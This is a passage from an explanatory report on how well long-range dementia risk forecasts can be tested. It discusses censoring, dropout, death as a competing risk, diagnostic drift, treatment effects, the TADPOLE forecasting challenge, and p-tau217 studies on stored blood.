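Because the AUC compares converters with non-converters, the number of conversions matters more than the number of participants. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 conversions. Suppose healthy volunteers convert at a rate of 1.5% a year and nobody leaves the study. Over ten years, 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9%, would convert, so the study would need about 720 people to reach 100 conversions.

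Now suppose that people also leave at a rate of 8% a year. The share whom researchers see convert falls to:

0.015 / (0.015 + 0.08) × [1 − exp(−0.95)] = 9.7%

The study now needs about 1,030 people. About 530 of them will leave before developing dementia, and only about 400 will complete the ten years without developing it.

A two-year study of the same volunteers would need nearly 3,400 people even if nobody dropped out. A ten-year study needs fewer participants, but its results come eight years later. If recruitment takes three years, the last ten-year outcome comes 13 years after the study opens.

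Even 100 conversions are few for checking calibration. In the study of 720, the highest-risk tenth would be 72 people. If 40% of them converted, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 51%, so a true risk of 30% would be hard to tell from one of 50%.

Large cohorts can also yield few cases. *Dementia Risk Score for a Population in Southern Europe* describes a Spanish cohort of 25,015 people in which 755, or 3.1%, developed dementia. The blood clocks in the previous section relied on about 60 cases in one cohort and about 20 in the other.

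### Conversions that nobody sees

If someone is still well when observation stops, researchers know only that dementia had not begun by then. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it affects more people the further ahead the forecast looks.

*A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the number of patients with known outcomes falls as the forecast period lengthens. Its model, built from NACC records, compares each patient with the 100 most similar patients in its training data. Of the patients, 31,079 did not have dementia at their first visit.

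| Years ahead | Patients whose status was known | Dementia among those patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.6% | 9.3% | 0.906 |
| 4 | 40.0% | 22.0% | 0.893 |
| 6 | 30.6% | 34.5% | 0.877 |
| 8 | 24.2% | 47.6% | 0.863 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 60.9% | 0.851 |

A patient who develops dementia in the first year counts as a ten-year case even if the records end there, but one who stays well counts as a non-case only if a clinic sees them without dementia at least ten years later. The records run from June 2005 to February 2023, so anyone who joined after February 2013 could become a ten-year case but not a ten-year non-case. The 61% figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 61% of these patients develop dementia within ten years.

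Known dementia cases make up 12% of the original 31,079 patients. If every patient of unknown status had developed dementia, the figure would be 92%. The counts alone can't narrow this range. Survival models can, but they require assumptions about what happened after each person's last visit.

The other gap is interval-censoring, the uncertainty about when dementia began between two visits. It matters less for a ten-year forecast than for a two-year one if visits stay equally frequent, but visits often become less frequent. According to *Machine learning based multi-modal prediction of future decline toward Alzheimer's disease* (Karaman, Mormino and Sabuncu, 2022), later phases of ADNI assessed healthy participants only every other year.

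Studies with long gaps between visits also miss some cases. Someone can develop dementia after one visit and die before the next, and the study will record a death without dementia. If people with dementia die at a rate of 20% a year and new cases arise evenly between visits, annual visits would miss about 9% of cases, visits every two years about 18%, and visits every five years about 37%.

In *The Incidence of Dementia in England and Wales* (2005), 1,219 participants died between two waves of assessment. Of these, 220 already had dementia, and the researchers did not know whether another 750 had developed it before they died. Based on earlier results, 443 of the 750 were at very low risk and 107 at very high risk. Adjusting for the deaths raised the estimated incidence only slightly, which the researchers attribute to the short gap of two years between waves.

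Ignoring these gaps biases estimates of the rate of disease and the effect of risk factors, according to earlier work summarised in *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own simulations suggest that researchers also need to account for interval-censoring when they calculate the AUC. Those simulations used the AUC to measure how well a disease diagnosis predicts death, so the size of the error may differ for forecasts of dementia.

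### People who leave are different from people who stay

Survival models usually assume that people who leave a study have the same future risk as similar people who stay. This assumption is reasonable for someone who moves to another city, but less so for someone who stops attending because they can no longer find the clinic.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 30% risk of developing dementia within ten years, and 300 of them do develop it. If 60% of those 300 leave the study before they are diagnosed, and 30% of the other 700 also leave, researchers will see 120 people with dementia and 490 without it. The observed risk will be about 20%, so a perfectly calibrated forecast will seem to overestimate the risk by half.

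The Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, which recruits from the general population of Olmsted County, Minnesota, could count the dementia cases that a study relying on visits would miss. A local project links medical records across the county, so the researchers could search the records of participants who had stopped attending. *Long-term associations between amyloid positron emission tomography, sex, apolipoprotein E* (Jack, Therneau and colleagues, 2022) reports on 4,984 people without dementia who were followed for a median of 9.4 years. Of the 712 who developed dementia, 418 (59%) did so after they had stopped attending in person. Medical records also miss cases, because they include dementia only if a doctor noticed it and wrote it down.

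Other cohorts also tend to lose people at higher risk:

| Cohort | Period | People who left or missed assessments |
|---|---|---|
| ARIC | 20 years | 67% with brain shrinkage, 58% without |
| Insight 46, Britain | 2.5 years | 16% with abnormal amyloid, 9% without |

The ARIC figures come from *Reflection on modern methods* and count anyone who did not complete all the follow-up examinations. Participants with shrinkage also had a higher rate of dementia. The British figures, from *Retention and longitudinal change in Insight 46*, cover people of almost exactly the same age, so age can't explain much of the difference.

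*Determining clinically meaningful decline in preclinical Alzheimer disease* reports that ADNI retained only 46% of its healthy participants at four years, compared with 69% in BioFINDER, a Swedish cohort. Dropout in ADNI was not significantly associated with age, sex, education, amyloid or memory at the start. This suggests that the participants who left did not initially differ much from those who stayed on these measures, but they may still have left because of later decline.

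Researchers can partly correct for the bias from dropout by giving more weight to the people who stay and resemble those who left. For example, if half of the 80-year-olds with poor memory scores leave, each one who stays counts twice. The weights can account only for differences that the study measured. They also become large and unstable when few people remain, as is usual after ten years.

### Death as a competing risk

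More people in the Mayo cohort died (1,852) than developed dementia (712), so a long-range forecast of dementia needs to account for death.

Take a group of older people with MCI who develop dementia at a constant rate of 0.10 a year and die without it at a rate of 0.07 a year. One way to estimate their risk is to treat each death as censored, as if the person had merely moved away:

Risk = 1 − exp(−0.10 × 10) = 63%

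This method assumes that those who died would have gone on to develop dementia at the same rate as everyone else. But nobody can develop dementia after dying. The share who actually develop it is:

Risk = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.07) × [1 − exp(−0.17 × 10)] = 48%

Of 100 people, 48 develop dementia within ten years, 34 die without it, and 18 are alive and free of dementia. The gap between the two methods is small at first and grows with the horizon:

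| Horizon | Deaths treated as censored | Share who develop dementia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 17% |
| 5 years | 39% | 34% |
| 10 years | 63% | 48% |
| 20 years | 86% | 57% |

A patient who asks how likely they are to get dementia in the next ten years should be told 48%, and a health service should use the same figure to plan how many memory clinic places it will need. The 63% assumes that nobody dies before developing dementia. It can be useful for studying the disease itself because it depends only on the dementia rate, whereas the 48% would also change if people began to live longer.

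Some patients want to know a third figure, the chance that they will have dementia if they are still alive in ten years. This chance depends on how long people live after dementia begins. If people with dementia die at a rate of 0.20 a year, about 46% of those alive after ten years will have it.

*Comparison of seven models for the progression patterns of multiple chronic conditions* shows the same gap in real data. It estimated the share of women who would develop dementia by each age, in groups defined by conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and stroke. Up to age 80, the Kaplan-Meier method, which treats deaths as censored, gave similar estimates to a method that counts death as a competing event. After that, the Kaplan-Meier estimates rose faster. A multistate model gave the lowest estimates, but it also allowed women to develop further conditions during the study, so its results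 depend on more than how it handles death.

The correction does not always make a visible difference. *Predicting the Risk of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia* used health records from Florida for 33,661 people with MCI, of whom 5,890 developed dementia. A model that treated death as a competing risk did not differ significantly from a standard Cox model. This may be because the study looked for risk factors. A Cox model that treats deaths as censored can still estimate how much a factor raises the dementia rate. The error described above appears when someone converts that rate into a ten-year risk.

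Death rates also affect comparisons between groups. Among 65-year-olds in the Mayo cohort who had high amyloid and carried APOE ε4, the estimated risk of dementia over the rest of their lives was 74% for women and 62% for men. Jack and colleagues attribute the difference partly to biology and partly to women's lower death rates. A forecast that omitted death would overstate the risk for both sexes, probably by more for men.

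Even the AUC requires a decision about death. Researchers can count someone who died in year four without dementia as a non-case, or leave them out because they were not alive and dementia-free in year ten. Jacqmin-Gadda, Blanche and colleagues used both approaches in *Prognostic Score for Predicting Risk of Dementia Over 10Years* when they tested a score based on cognitive tests in 3,777 French people aged 65 or over. Their model also allowed for interval-censoring. Few of the models in the earlier sections account for both death and interval-censoring.

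### What changes before the result is in

A forecast made in 2026 for 2036 assumes that dementia and the way doctors diagnose it will change little in ten years. Statisticians call such changes drift.

A longer-range forecast is harder to check partly because diagnostic criteria can change in the meantime. The Amsterdam memory clinic cohort changed its criteria for MCI in 2012, according to the tables in Vermeulen and colleagues, so MCI refers to a somewhat different group of patients before and after that year. *Dementia incidence trend in England and Wales, 2002–19* applied the same definition of dementia throughout, because changes in criteria and clinical practice could distort a trend based on doctors' diagnoses. The same approach would help test a long-range forecast, although patients may care more about the diagnosis a doctor would give them.

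Diagnostic criteria can also change in a way that favours a model. If doctors in 2036 use p-tau217 to decide whether a patient's dementia is due to Alzheimer's disease, the test will help define the outcome it predicted in 2026.

Measurement methods also change. Each phase of ADNI collected its data slightly differently, as Karaman and colleagues point out. Small differences matter most near a threshold. If a new version of a blood test read 10% higher than the old one, someone with a %p-tau217 of 3.8% would get 4.2% and cross the 4.06% threshold without any change in their brain. By the time researchers can score a ten-year forecast, laboratories may no longer offer the test it used.

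The incidence of dementia may also rise or fall between generations, as education and heart health change. Suppose researchers build a model on people who developed dementia at a rate of 3% a year, which implies a ten-year risk of 26%. If the rate then falls by 2% of its value each year, it will be about 2.5% for people of the same age ten years later. Their ten-year risk will be about 22%, even if the rate falls no further. The model may still rank them correctly by risk, but it will overstate how high their risk is.

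### Forecasts that change their own outcome

New treatments are a special kind of drift because doctors may prescribe them based on the forecast. Petersen and colleagues note that treatments for early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease are now available in some countries, and that treating people before symptoms begin may work better.

Suppose a model correctly gives 500 people a 40% risk of dementia within five years if they receive no treatment. Doctors then treat them all with a drug that lowers the rate at which people develop dementia by 30%. Their five-year risk falls to 30%, so 150 people develop dementia instead of 200. The forecast has helped to prevent or delay 50 cases, but someone who compares it with the outcomes will conclude that it was a third too high.

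The model's ranking will also look worse. Its AUC would have been 0.62 without treatment, but treatment brings the two groups' risks closer together and lowers the AUC to 0.57. If the drug had brought the first group's risk down to 20%, the AUC would have been 0.50, and the forecast would have seemed worthless even though it had directed treatment to the right people, a problem known as the treatment paradox.

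Leaving treated people out of the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because doctors don't choose patients for treatment at random. Untreated people with a high predicted risk may be frailer than those treated, or may have refused treatment because they felt well. Researchers need to state whether a model predicts risk with or without treatment, and to record who received which treatment and when.

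Treatment can also make the markers misleading. Jack and colleagues note that antibodies against amyloid can reduce the amount in the brain. An amyloid clock would then place a treated person at an earlier point in the disease, even if their tau and brain damage were unchanged.

A forecast can also look more accurate than it is if the doctor who makes the diagnosis knows it and tests high-risk patients sooner. The Amsterdam researchers kept their blood results from the doctors, but withholding a forecast for ten years would be hard to justify if an effective treatment existed.

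### How a longer horizon can flatter a model

Some models score better at longer horizons, even though forecasts should become less accurate the further ahead they go. Karaman and colleagues found both patterns in the same data. They trained neural networks on data from 1,404 ADNI participants, using test scores, genes, spinal fluid and scans from the start of the study to predict each person's diagnosis over the next five years.

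Among the 615 people who were cognitively normal at the start, the best model's AUC for conversion to MCI was 0.90 at one year and more than 0.06 lower at five years. Among the 789 with MCI, the AUC for conversion to Alzheimer's dementia rose with the horizon in all three types of model. Taken at face value, this means that dementia in someone with MCI is easier to predict five years ahead than one year ahead.

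Part of the explanation may be the way the study counted people. Anyone who had converted remained a converter in every later year, even after leaving the study. Someone who had not converted counted only in years when they had a visit. These are the numbers for the MCI group:

| Year | Had converted | Seen and still had MCI | Converters as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 674 | 14% |
| 2 | 218 | 431 | 34% |
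| 3 | 261 | 317 | 45% |
| 4 | 286 | 202 | 59% |
| 5 | 292 | 127 | 70% |

By year five, the comparison no longer included 370 of the 789 people, none of whom had been seen to convert. A rough survival calculation from the same counts gives a five-year conversion rate of about 49% instead of 70%, assuming that those who left had the same risk as those who stayed.

Some measures look better simply because a larger share of people convert. Suppose a test correctly identifies 80% of converters and 80% of non-converters at every horizon. When 14% of people convert, only 39% of those who test positive will be converters. When 70% convert, the figure is 90%, although the test is no better at telling the two groups apart.

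The AUC depends on which non-converters remain in the study, though not on the share of converters. The first section described 300 people in three equal groups with five-year risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. A model that gave each group the right risk had an AUC of 0.69. Suppose researchers count all the converters but still see only 80% of the non-converters in the low-risk group, 50% in the middle group and 20% in the high-risk group. The AUC rises to 0.80 because most of the high-risk people who stayed well are missing, and the model would have ranked them above some converters.

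ADNI shows some sign of this pattern. Among healthy participants who had not converted, those whose last visit came early tended to have a higher predicted risk. For people last seen before the end of year two, the average predicted chance of MCI passed 50% at around year four. The neural network used only baseline data, but that included which baseline tests were missing. The missing tests may have indicated which phase of ADNI a person had joined, and so how long their follow-up was likely to be.

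Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same counting rule applied to the healthy group, whose AUC fell. The groups also differed in how many people were about to convert. Of the 674 people who still had MCI after one year, about 180 (27%) converted by year five. In the healthy group, only about 40 of the 427 non-converters seen at one year (9%) converted later. A one-year forecast for the MCI group had to separate these later converters from people who converted slightly sooner, and the study rounded visits to the nearest year, so a visit at 15 months could count as year one. By year five, most of the borderline cases had converted.

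For healthy people, the weakness of early signs at longer range probably matters more than selection. Someone who will develop MCI within a year may already score close to the cut-off, while someone who will develop it in year five may still score like everyone else. The two effects could explain why the AUC rose in people with MCI but fell in healthy people, with selection adding to the rise and perhaps hiding some of the fall.

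The fall could also be chance, because only 14 healthy people had converted by year one. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.90 based on so few converters has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, which is larger than the fall. Karaman and colleagues averaged their results over 200 random splits of the data, but every split drew on the same 14 people.

The study also excluded 87 people with MCI who later returned to normal, 18 whose diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia was later reversed, and 23 healthy people who converted and then reverted. It reports that including these people did not change the main conclusions. A more useful check would be to test the forecasts at every horizon on the same people, using weights to account for those who left the study, and see whether the AUC in MCI still rises with the horizon.

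Later work has not settled the question. In Ez-zizi and colleagues' NACC model, the AUC fell from 0.906 at two years to 0.851 at ten, a steady decline like the one in Karaman's healthy group. However, they tested healthy people and people with MCI together, so their result doesn't show how the AUC changes with longer forecasts in people with MCI alone.

In the same study, whether the forecasts seemed to get better or worse at longer range depended on the measure. As the AUC fell, the share of positive forecasts that proved correct rose from 36.5% at two years to 81.5% at ten, mostly because dementia cases made up a growing share of the patients with a known outcome. If a quarter of patients developed dementia within ten years instead of 61%, about 49% of the same model's positive forecasts would be correct.

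Calibration also seemed better at eight years than at two, but this may be only because two inflated numbers happened to agree. At two years, the average predicted risk was 24%, and 9% of people developed dementia. At eight years, the figures were 50% and 48%. The researchers had added artificial dementia cases to the training data, which tends to raise predicted risks, and the loss of non-cases had raised the observed rate.

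Xia and colleagues found that performance varied with the horizon both between and within studies, but they did not describe a consistent direction. The best marker may also depend on the horizon. In the Amsterdam clinic, the p-tau217 model predicted most accurately for people with MCI up to about three and a half years, but Honey and colleagues found that the GFAP model did better at five years. A study that reports only its best horizon can therefore make either marker look better.

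Forecasts of death show a similar rise. U.S. Medicine describes a model that predicts death among people with dementia. Its AUC was 0.73 at one year, 0.75 at five and 0.84 at ten. By ten years, most people with dementia have probably died, so the few survivors may be unusually young or healthy and easy to pick out. When researchers tested the model on a second cohort, they reported AUCs of 0.73 at one year and 0.74 at five, but none at ten.

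## What happened when forecasts were fixed before the data existed?

Researchers usually test dementia models on outcomes already recorded. Even without meaning to, they can adjust the model, the outcome or the choice of participants until the results look good. The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) challenge prevented this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes were recorded. Prize entries closed in November 2017, and the forecasts covered January 2018 onwards. TADPOLE is probably still the clearest test of its kind, although it checked much less of a five-year forecast than its design suggests.

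### How the competition worked

*TADPOLE Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2018) describes a forecasting competition whose organisers listed 896 ADNI participants they expected to continue into the study's next phase. Teams received these people's past scans, test scores and other records as part of a training set of 1,667 people. Nobody knew when each person's next visit would be, so teams had to submit a forecast for every month of the next five years.

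Each forecast gave the probabilities that the person would have normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia. It also predicted the person's score on the ADAS-Cog13, a set of memory, language and attention tasks on which a higher score is worse, and the volume of their ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks. If Anna had been on the list, a team might have given her a 75% chance of having MCI in March 2019 and predicted an ADAS-Cog13 score of 16, with a 50% chance that the true score would be between 13 and 19.

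ADNI's data are public, so TADPOLE's organisers couldn't keep existing answers secret and required forecasts before the test data existed. Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) reviewed seven competitions in *Ten years of image analysis and machine learning competitions in dementia*, and only TADPOLE did this. Another competition that tested entrants on ADNI data supplied fake test records as a safeguard.

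Locking the forecasts removes several biases, because outcomes can't leak into the training data and teams can't tune their models to the answers. TADPOLE also limited each participant to three entries, so nobody could submit dozens of variants and win by luck. The organisers published their scoring rules before they analysed the test data, and they later reported every entry's results, whereas researchers don't usually publish their failed models.

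The test participants still came from the same study as the training data, and people could still drop out. The organisers had expected about 330 people in the test set but got 219. Presumably some of the others had left ADNI and the rest had not yet had their next visit.

### The results

Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*, compare 92 submissions from 33 teams. Of these, 58 used people's full histories and 34 used only their latest visit. The table covers the full-history forecasts.

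| Forecast | Diagnosis: AUC | Diagnosis: balanced accuracy | ADAS-Cog13 error, points | Ventricle error, % of skull volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry on each measure | 0.931 | 0.850 | 4.70 | 0.41 |
| Frog, the overall winner | 0.931 | 0.849 | 4.85 | 0.45 |
| Repeating the last known value | 0.774 | 0.792 | 7.05 | 0.63 |
| Mixed-effects model with APOE | 0.822 | 0.749 | 4.75 | 0.57 |
| Mixed-effects model without APOE | 0.846 | 0.706 | 4.19 | 0.56 |
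| Best of 100 randomised forecasts | 0.800 | 0.803 | 4.52 | 0.46 |
| Mean of all entries | 0.920 | 0.835 | 3.75 | 0.48 |
| Median of all entries | 0.925 | 0.857 | 5.12 | 0.38 |

The AUC here is an average over the three pairs of diagnoses. Balanced accuracy uses only the most likely diagnosis in each forecast. For each diagnosis, it averages the share of people with that diagnosis who were forecast to have it and the share of people without it who were forecast not to have it, and then it averages the three results. The errors in the last two columns are average gaps between the forecast and the measured value.

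Frog, a team at the drug company Genentech, used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its model used about 70 measurements and 420 summaries of a person's history, such as the highest past value or the rate of change. The model predicted diagnosis significantly better than every other entry except one, a random forest with an AUC of 0.921. For ventricle volume, the best entry's error was about a quarter lower than the best simple benchmark's.

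The mixed-effects benchmarks are simple statistical models that fit a line to each person's past scores and use age to extend it. The version without the APOE gene had a lower ADAS-Cog13 error than any team's entry, but the organisers had not fixed that version in advance. According to the competition's results page, TADPOLE Challenge (2019), they discovered while drafting their paper that dropping APOE reduced the error considerably. Locked forecasts should prevent this kind of after-the-fact choice. The version with APOE, which teams could see before the deadline, had an error of 4.75, slightly worse than the best entry's 4.70.

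Marinescu and colleagues also looked for features that the better entries shared. Teams that used spinal fluid and diffusion MRI, which shows damage to the brain's wiring, tended to forecast diagnoses better. The comparison covered 21 features of fewer than 50 methods, so chance could easily produce such a pattern. Only 19% of the visits in the histories had spinal fluid results and 8% had diffusion scans. The teams that used these data may have been more thorough in general.

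### How much of the diagnosis score came from foreseeing decline?

Scoring forecasts made before the data existed probably did little to test whether models could predict progression. Of the 213 people with a diagnosis at the scored visit, only 18 had moved to a worse category since the previous phase of ADNI, nine to MCI and nine to dementia. A model could therefore do well mainly by identifying each person's present state.

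The AUC also makes the winner's advantage look larger than it was. Repeating the last diagnosis gives every category a probability of 0 or 100%, which leaves many people tied. A model with graded probabilities can break those ties by ranking someone with severe memory problems above someone who barely meets the criteria for MCI. Frog beat the repeated diagnosis by 0.157 on the AUC, but by only 0.057 on balanced accuracy, which ignores such gradations. Of the 55 full-history entries that forecast diagnosis, only 15 beat the repeated diagnosis on balanced accuracy. One entry, a decision tree designed by a clinician, got the same scores as the repeated diagnosis on both measures.

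The entry with the highest balanced accuracy, 0.850, made the even simpler assumption that people with normal cognition or dementia would never change diagnosis. Its model, from a team in Paris, forecast only the move from MCI to dementia.

Some of the winner's lead may have come from avoiding the benchmark's other errors rather than from predicting decline. If the 18 conversions had been the only changes, and the nine people with new dementia had all previously had MCI, repeating the last diagnosis would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.91 instead of 0.79. So the diagnosis that the benchmark used must have differed from the one at the scored visit for a fair number of other people too. They may have returned to a milder category, or their last recorded diagnosis may have been old or missing. A model could correct some of these errors by using their other test results.

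The entries that used only the latest visit support the same conclusion. Their best AUC for diagnosis was 0.905, not far below the 0.931 for full histories. This is good news for trial designers, who often have data from only one visit when they select volunteers. But it is also consistent with a test in which recent data provide most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

Separate results for people whose diagnosis changed would show how well the models predicted decline, but there were only 18 such people, so those results would be very uncertain.

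### The winner's ranges were badly sized

For test scores and ventricle volume, each team also gave a range that should have contained the true value half the time. The organisers chose 50% ranges instead of the usual 95% because about as many results should then fall inside as outside, which makes errors in either direction easier to measure. The coverage score is:

Coverage score = |share of results inside the range − 0.5|

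A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 0.5, when the ranges contain either everyone's result or nobody's.

Frog scored 0.44 for the ADAS-Cog13 and 0.47 for ventricle volume. The formula discards the sign, so Frog's ADAS-Cog13 ranges could have contained either 6% or 94% of the true scores. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecasts, the ranges were either about nine times too narrow or nearly three times too wide.

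The error matters because someone planning their care needs to know how far off a forecast might be. A team could ignore the ranges and still win, since the rankings did not count them. Another entry, VikingAI-Sigmoid, did produce good ranges for the ADAS-Cog13, with a coverage score of 0.02. Marinescu and colleagues urge future competitions to score the ranges.

### Did the cognitive forecasts really do no better than chance?

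Alzforum's *TADPOLE Challenge* says the competition awarded no prize for the ADAS-Cog13 because "No submission did better than chance". This is harsher than the results justify. The organisers made 100 randomised forecasts by adding noise to each person's last known value, then compared the entries with the best of them. This is a reasonable guard against lucky winners when there are dozens of entries, but the best of 100 attempts, chosen using the actual outcomes, is much harder to beat than an ordinary guess. Repeating each person's last score gave an error of 7.05 points, and most entries did better.

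The drop in error from 7.05 points to 4.52 in the best randomised forecast is also odd, because noise that varies independently from person to person almost always makes a forecast worse over a group of this size. The most likely explanation is that the noise in this forecast happened to shift most people's scores in the same, correct direction. In that case, the last known scores were systematically too high or too low, and a team could gain more by getting the general level right than by predicting who would decline.

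Marinescu and colleagues report that most of the methods entered consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated scores across the test group. They suggest this happened partly because the people in the test set were older than those in the training data.

This may also explain why the mean of all the entries had an error of 3.75 points, lower than any single entry. Averaging helps when errors go in different directions. If two models forecast scores of 14 and 22 for someone who then scores 18, their average is exactly right, but if both forecast 22, averaging does nothing. The median of the entries had an error of 5.12 points. A gap that large between the mean and the median suggests that most entries were wrong in the same direction and that some extreme forecasts moved the mean closer to the true scores. Seven entries had average errors of more than 11 points. If those errors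 all went in the opposite direction to most entries' errors, they could have moved the mean by about two points.

Averaging lost its advantage for cognition when forecasts used a single visit, where the mean of all entries had an error of 4.58 points, compared with 4.23 for the mixed-effects model without APOE. Averaging was more dependable for diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.920 from full histories and 0.917 from a single visit. Combining models is therefore a sensible default for diagnosis, but the 3.75-point error is weak evidence that it solves the problem of forecasting test scores.

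### Are cognitive tests poor endpoints for trials?

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of forecasting the ADAS-Cog13 casts doubt on using it to select trial participants or as a trial's main outcome. They note that trials often treat a change of four points as meaningful, and that no submitted forecast had an average error below four. They acknowledge that the scored period may have been too short, and that forecasts might be more accurate over longer periods with more decline.

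The short period could explain much of the difficulty. Suppose people's true rates of decline vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points a year, each test has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the forecaster knows everyone's true starting level. The table compares a forecast that uses the average decline for everyone with one that uses each person's true rate.

| Horizon | Average error, same decline for everyone | Average error, true rates known | Reduction |
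|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 18% |
| 5 years | 6.4 points | 2.4 points | 63% |

Perfect knowledge of who is declining fastest would barely improve a forecast 1.4 years ahead, but it would remove most of the error at five years. The real test group also had little decline to detect, because 94 of the 219 people had normal cognition, with an average MMSE score of 29.1 out of 30.

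Another weakness of the argument about endpoints is that a trial compares the averages of two groups, which doesn't require predicting each participant's score. If individual scores vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 500 has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so a treatment effect of one point would usually be detectable. Noisy scores make trials larger and more expensive, but they don't make the outcome invalid. Ventricle volume is easier to forecast, but patients care about whether they can remember and reason.

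TADPOLE's results are a reason to be cautious about short-range forecasts of individual cognitive scores, but they are not strong evidence against using cognitive tests to judge a treatment. They are more relevant to selecting trial participants. A team that can't forecast whose score will fall can't use that forecast to fill a trial with people who are likely to decline, though it could still select people by their risk of a worse diagnosis.

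### The years that nobody scored

The published scoring covers visits up to about April 2019, roughly the first quarter of the 60-month forecast period. Most people had only one scored visit in that time, so the organisers checked about one of each person's 60 monthly forecasts. Marinescu and colleagues planned to repeat the scoring with later data, which would have included more conversions and tested forecasts further into the future.

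No such results appear to have followed. The news log on the competition's website, TADPOLE Challenge, ends in February 2021 without reporting any. The forecasts run to the end of 2022, and that phase of ADNI continued until 2023, so much of the data needed to score them should exist. Anyone who still has the original submissions could score them now as fairly as at the time. New entries can't be tested as fairly, because the organisers made the test data public in December 2019.

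No later competition seems to have repeated the design. Researchers have instead reused the data and tested models on people from other studies. Reuse can undo the separation between training and test data that made TADPOLE valuable. For example, *Adaptive Penalized Doubly Robust Regression for Longitudinal Data* (2026) describes training a model on the competition's main training set and using the 896 people on the forecast list as an external test where possible. But those 896 people are also in the training set, so unless researchers remove the overlap, they are testing the model on people it was trained on.

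Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) published the most informative follow-up, *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*. They trained Frog's method and four others on ADNI data and tested them on 2,312 people from Australia, Singapore and the United States. The table shows four of the five methods' AUCs for diagnosis.

| Method | ADNI | AIBL, Australia | MACC, Singapore | OASIS, United States |
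|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.960 | 0.702 |
| Frog's inputs with a neural network | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.958 | 0.794 |
| MinimalRNN, a neural network | 0.916 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.739 |
| AD Course Map, a disease progression model | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.743 |

Frog did slightly better in Singapore than in ADNI, but much worse in OASIS. The mix of participants may explain part of this. The Singapore cohort came from memory clinics, and 38% already had dementia at the start, so many people's diagnoses were probably easy to tell apart. In OASIS, only 27 of 1,260 participants had MCI at the start, and 72% of visits had no MRI data.

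Zhang and colleagues forecast up to six years ahead, much further than TADPOLE's published scoring, and the neural network version of Frog kept its advantage throughout. They measured cognition with the MMSE because some of the cohorts lacked the ADAS-Cog13. AD Course Map was the weakest of the five methods at predicting diagnosis overall but among the best at forecasting MMSE scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which it outperformed 56 TADPOLE algorithms at predicting cognition. Cognitive scores may therefore be more predictable than the competition suggested, although these researchers tested their models on outcomes that already existed. None of the five methods was a simple benchmark, such as repeating the last score.

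Bron and colleagues recommend another way to keep the answers hidden. Teams would submit finished programs instead of forecasts, and hospitals would run them on private records. This would allow a blind test on ordinary patients without waiting several years, but the organisers would have to make sure nobody had tuned a program to those records.

An October 2026 study shows why such tests should also check the predicted probabilities. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* describes testing finished models on 1,152 OASIS participants after screening out 135 others. For progression by the next visit, the best model had an AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.710 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But the predicted probabilities of progression differed from the observed frequencies by 40 percentage points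 on average. A correction carried over from the original data reduced the gap only to 30 points.

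## What else can be tested before the outcomes are known?

A ten-year version of TADPOLE that opened today would not have results until the late 2030s. Researchers have several quicker tests, each for a different part of a long-range forecast. The most direct test uses blood that clinics froze decades ago.

### New tests on old blood

Researchers can run a new test today on blood that was stored when people joined a cohort, and compare the results with what has happened to those people since. The laboratory staff must not know who fell ill. Ideally, the researchers also fix the model and its cut-offs before they see any results.

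*Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 and Incident Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (Shadyab, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the longest such study of p-tau217. The blood samples came from 2,766 American women who had joined a hormone therapy trial between 1996 and 1999, when they were 65 to 79 and cognitively unimpaired. The samples were stored at −70 °C until 2024. By then researchers had followed the women for a median of 14.1 years and a maximum of 25.2, and 752 had developed dementia. Each standard deviation increase in p-tau217 (on a log scale) was associated with about three times the rate of dementia.

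The timing of the increased risk is more informative than the average. Women in the highest quarter of p-tau217 levels began to develop MCI or dementia at a higher rate soon after they gave blood. Women in the second-highest quarter showed a higher incidence of dementia only after about 15 years, so a ten-year study would probably have grouped them with the low-risk women.

A German study shows how accuracy falls with time. In *Predictive value of plasma p-tau217 for Alzheimer’s dementia*, Trares, Duman and colleagues (2026) tested stored blood from 779 people in a population cohort with up to 17 years of follow-up. The table gives AUCs for cases that doctors diagnosed in the first nine years and for those they diagnosed later. The blood panel includes GFAP and neurofilament light (NfL), a protein that damaged nerve fibres release.

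| Predictors | Outcome | Years 0–9 | Years 9–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-tau217 | Any dementia | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| p-tau217, p-tau181, GFAP, NfL | Alzheimer's dementia | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| p-tau217, GFAP, NfL, age, sex, body mass index, APOE ε4 | Alzheimer's dementia | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Even the early figures somewhat overstate accuracy. The comparison group included only people who were never diagnosed with dementia during the study, so the nine-year test left out everyone diagnosed in years 9 to 17. A doctor making a nine-year forecast can't leave those people out, and of everyone still undiagnosed at nine years, their blood probably looks the most like that of the early cases.

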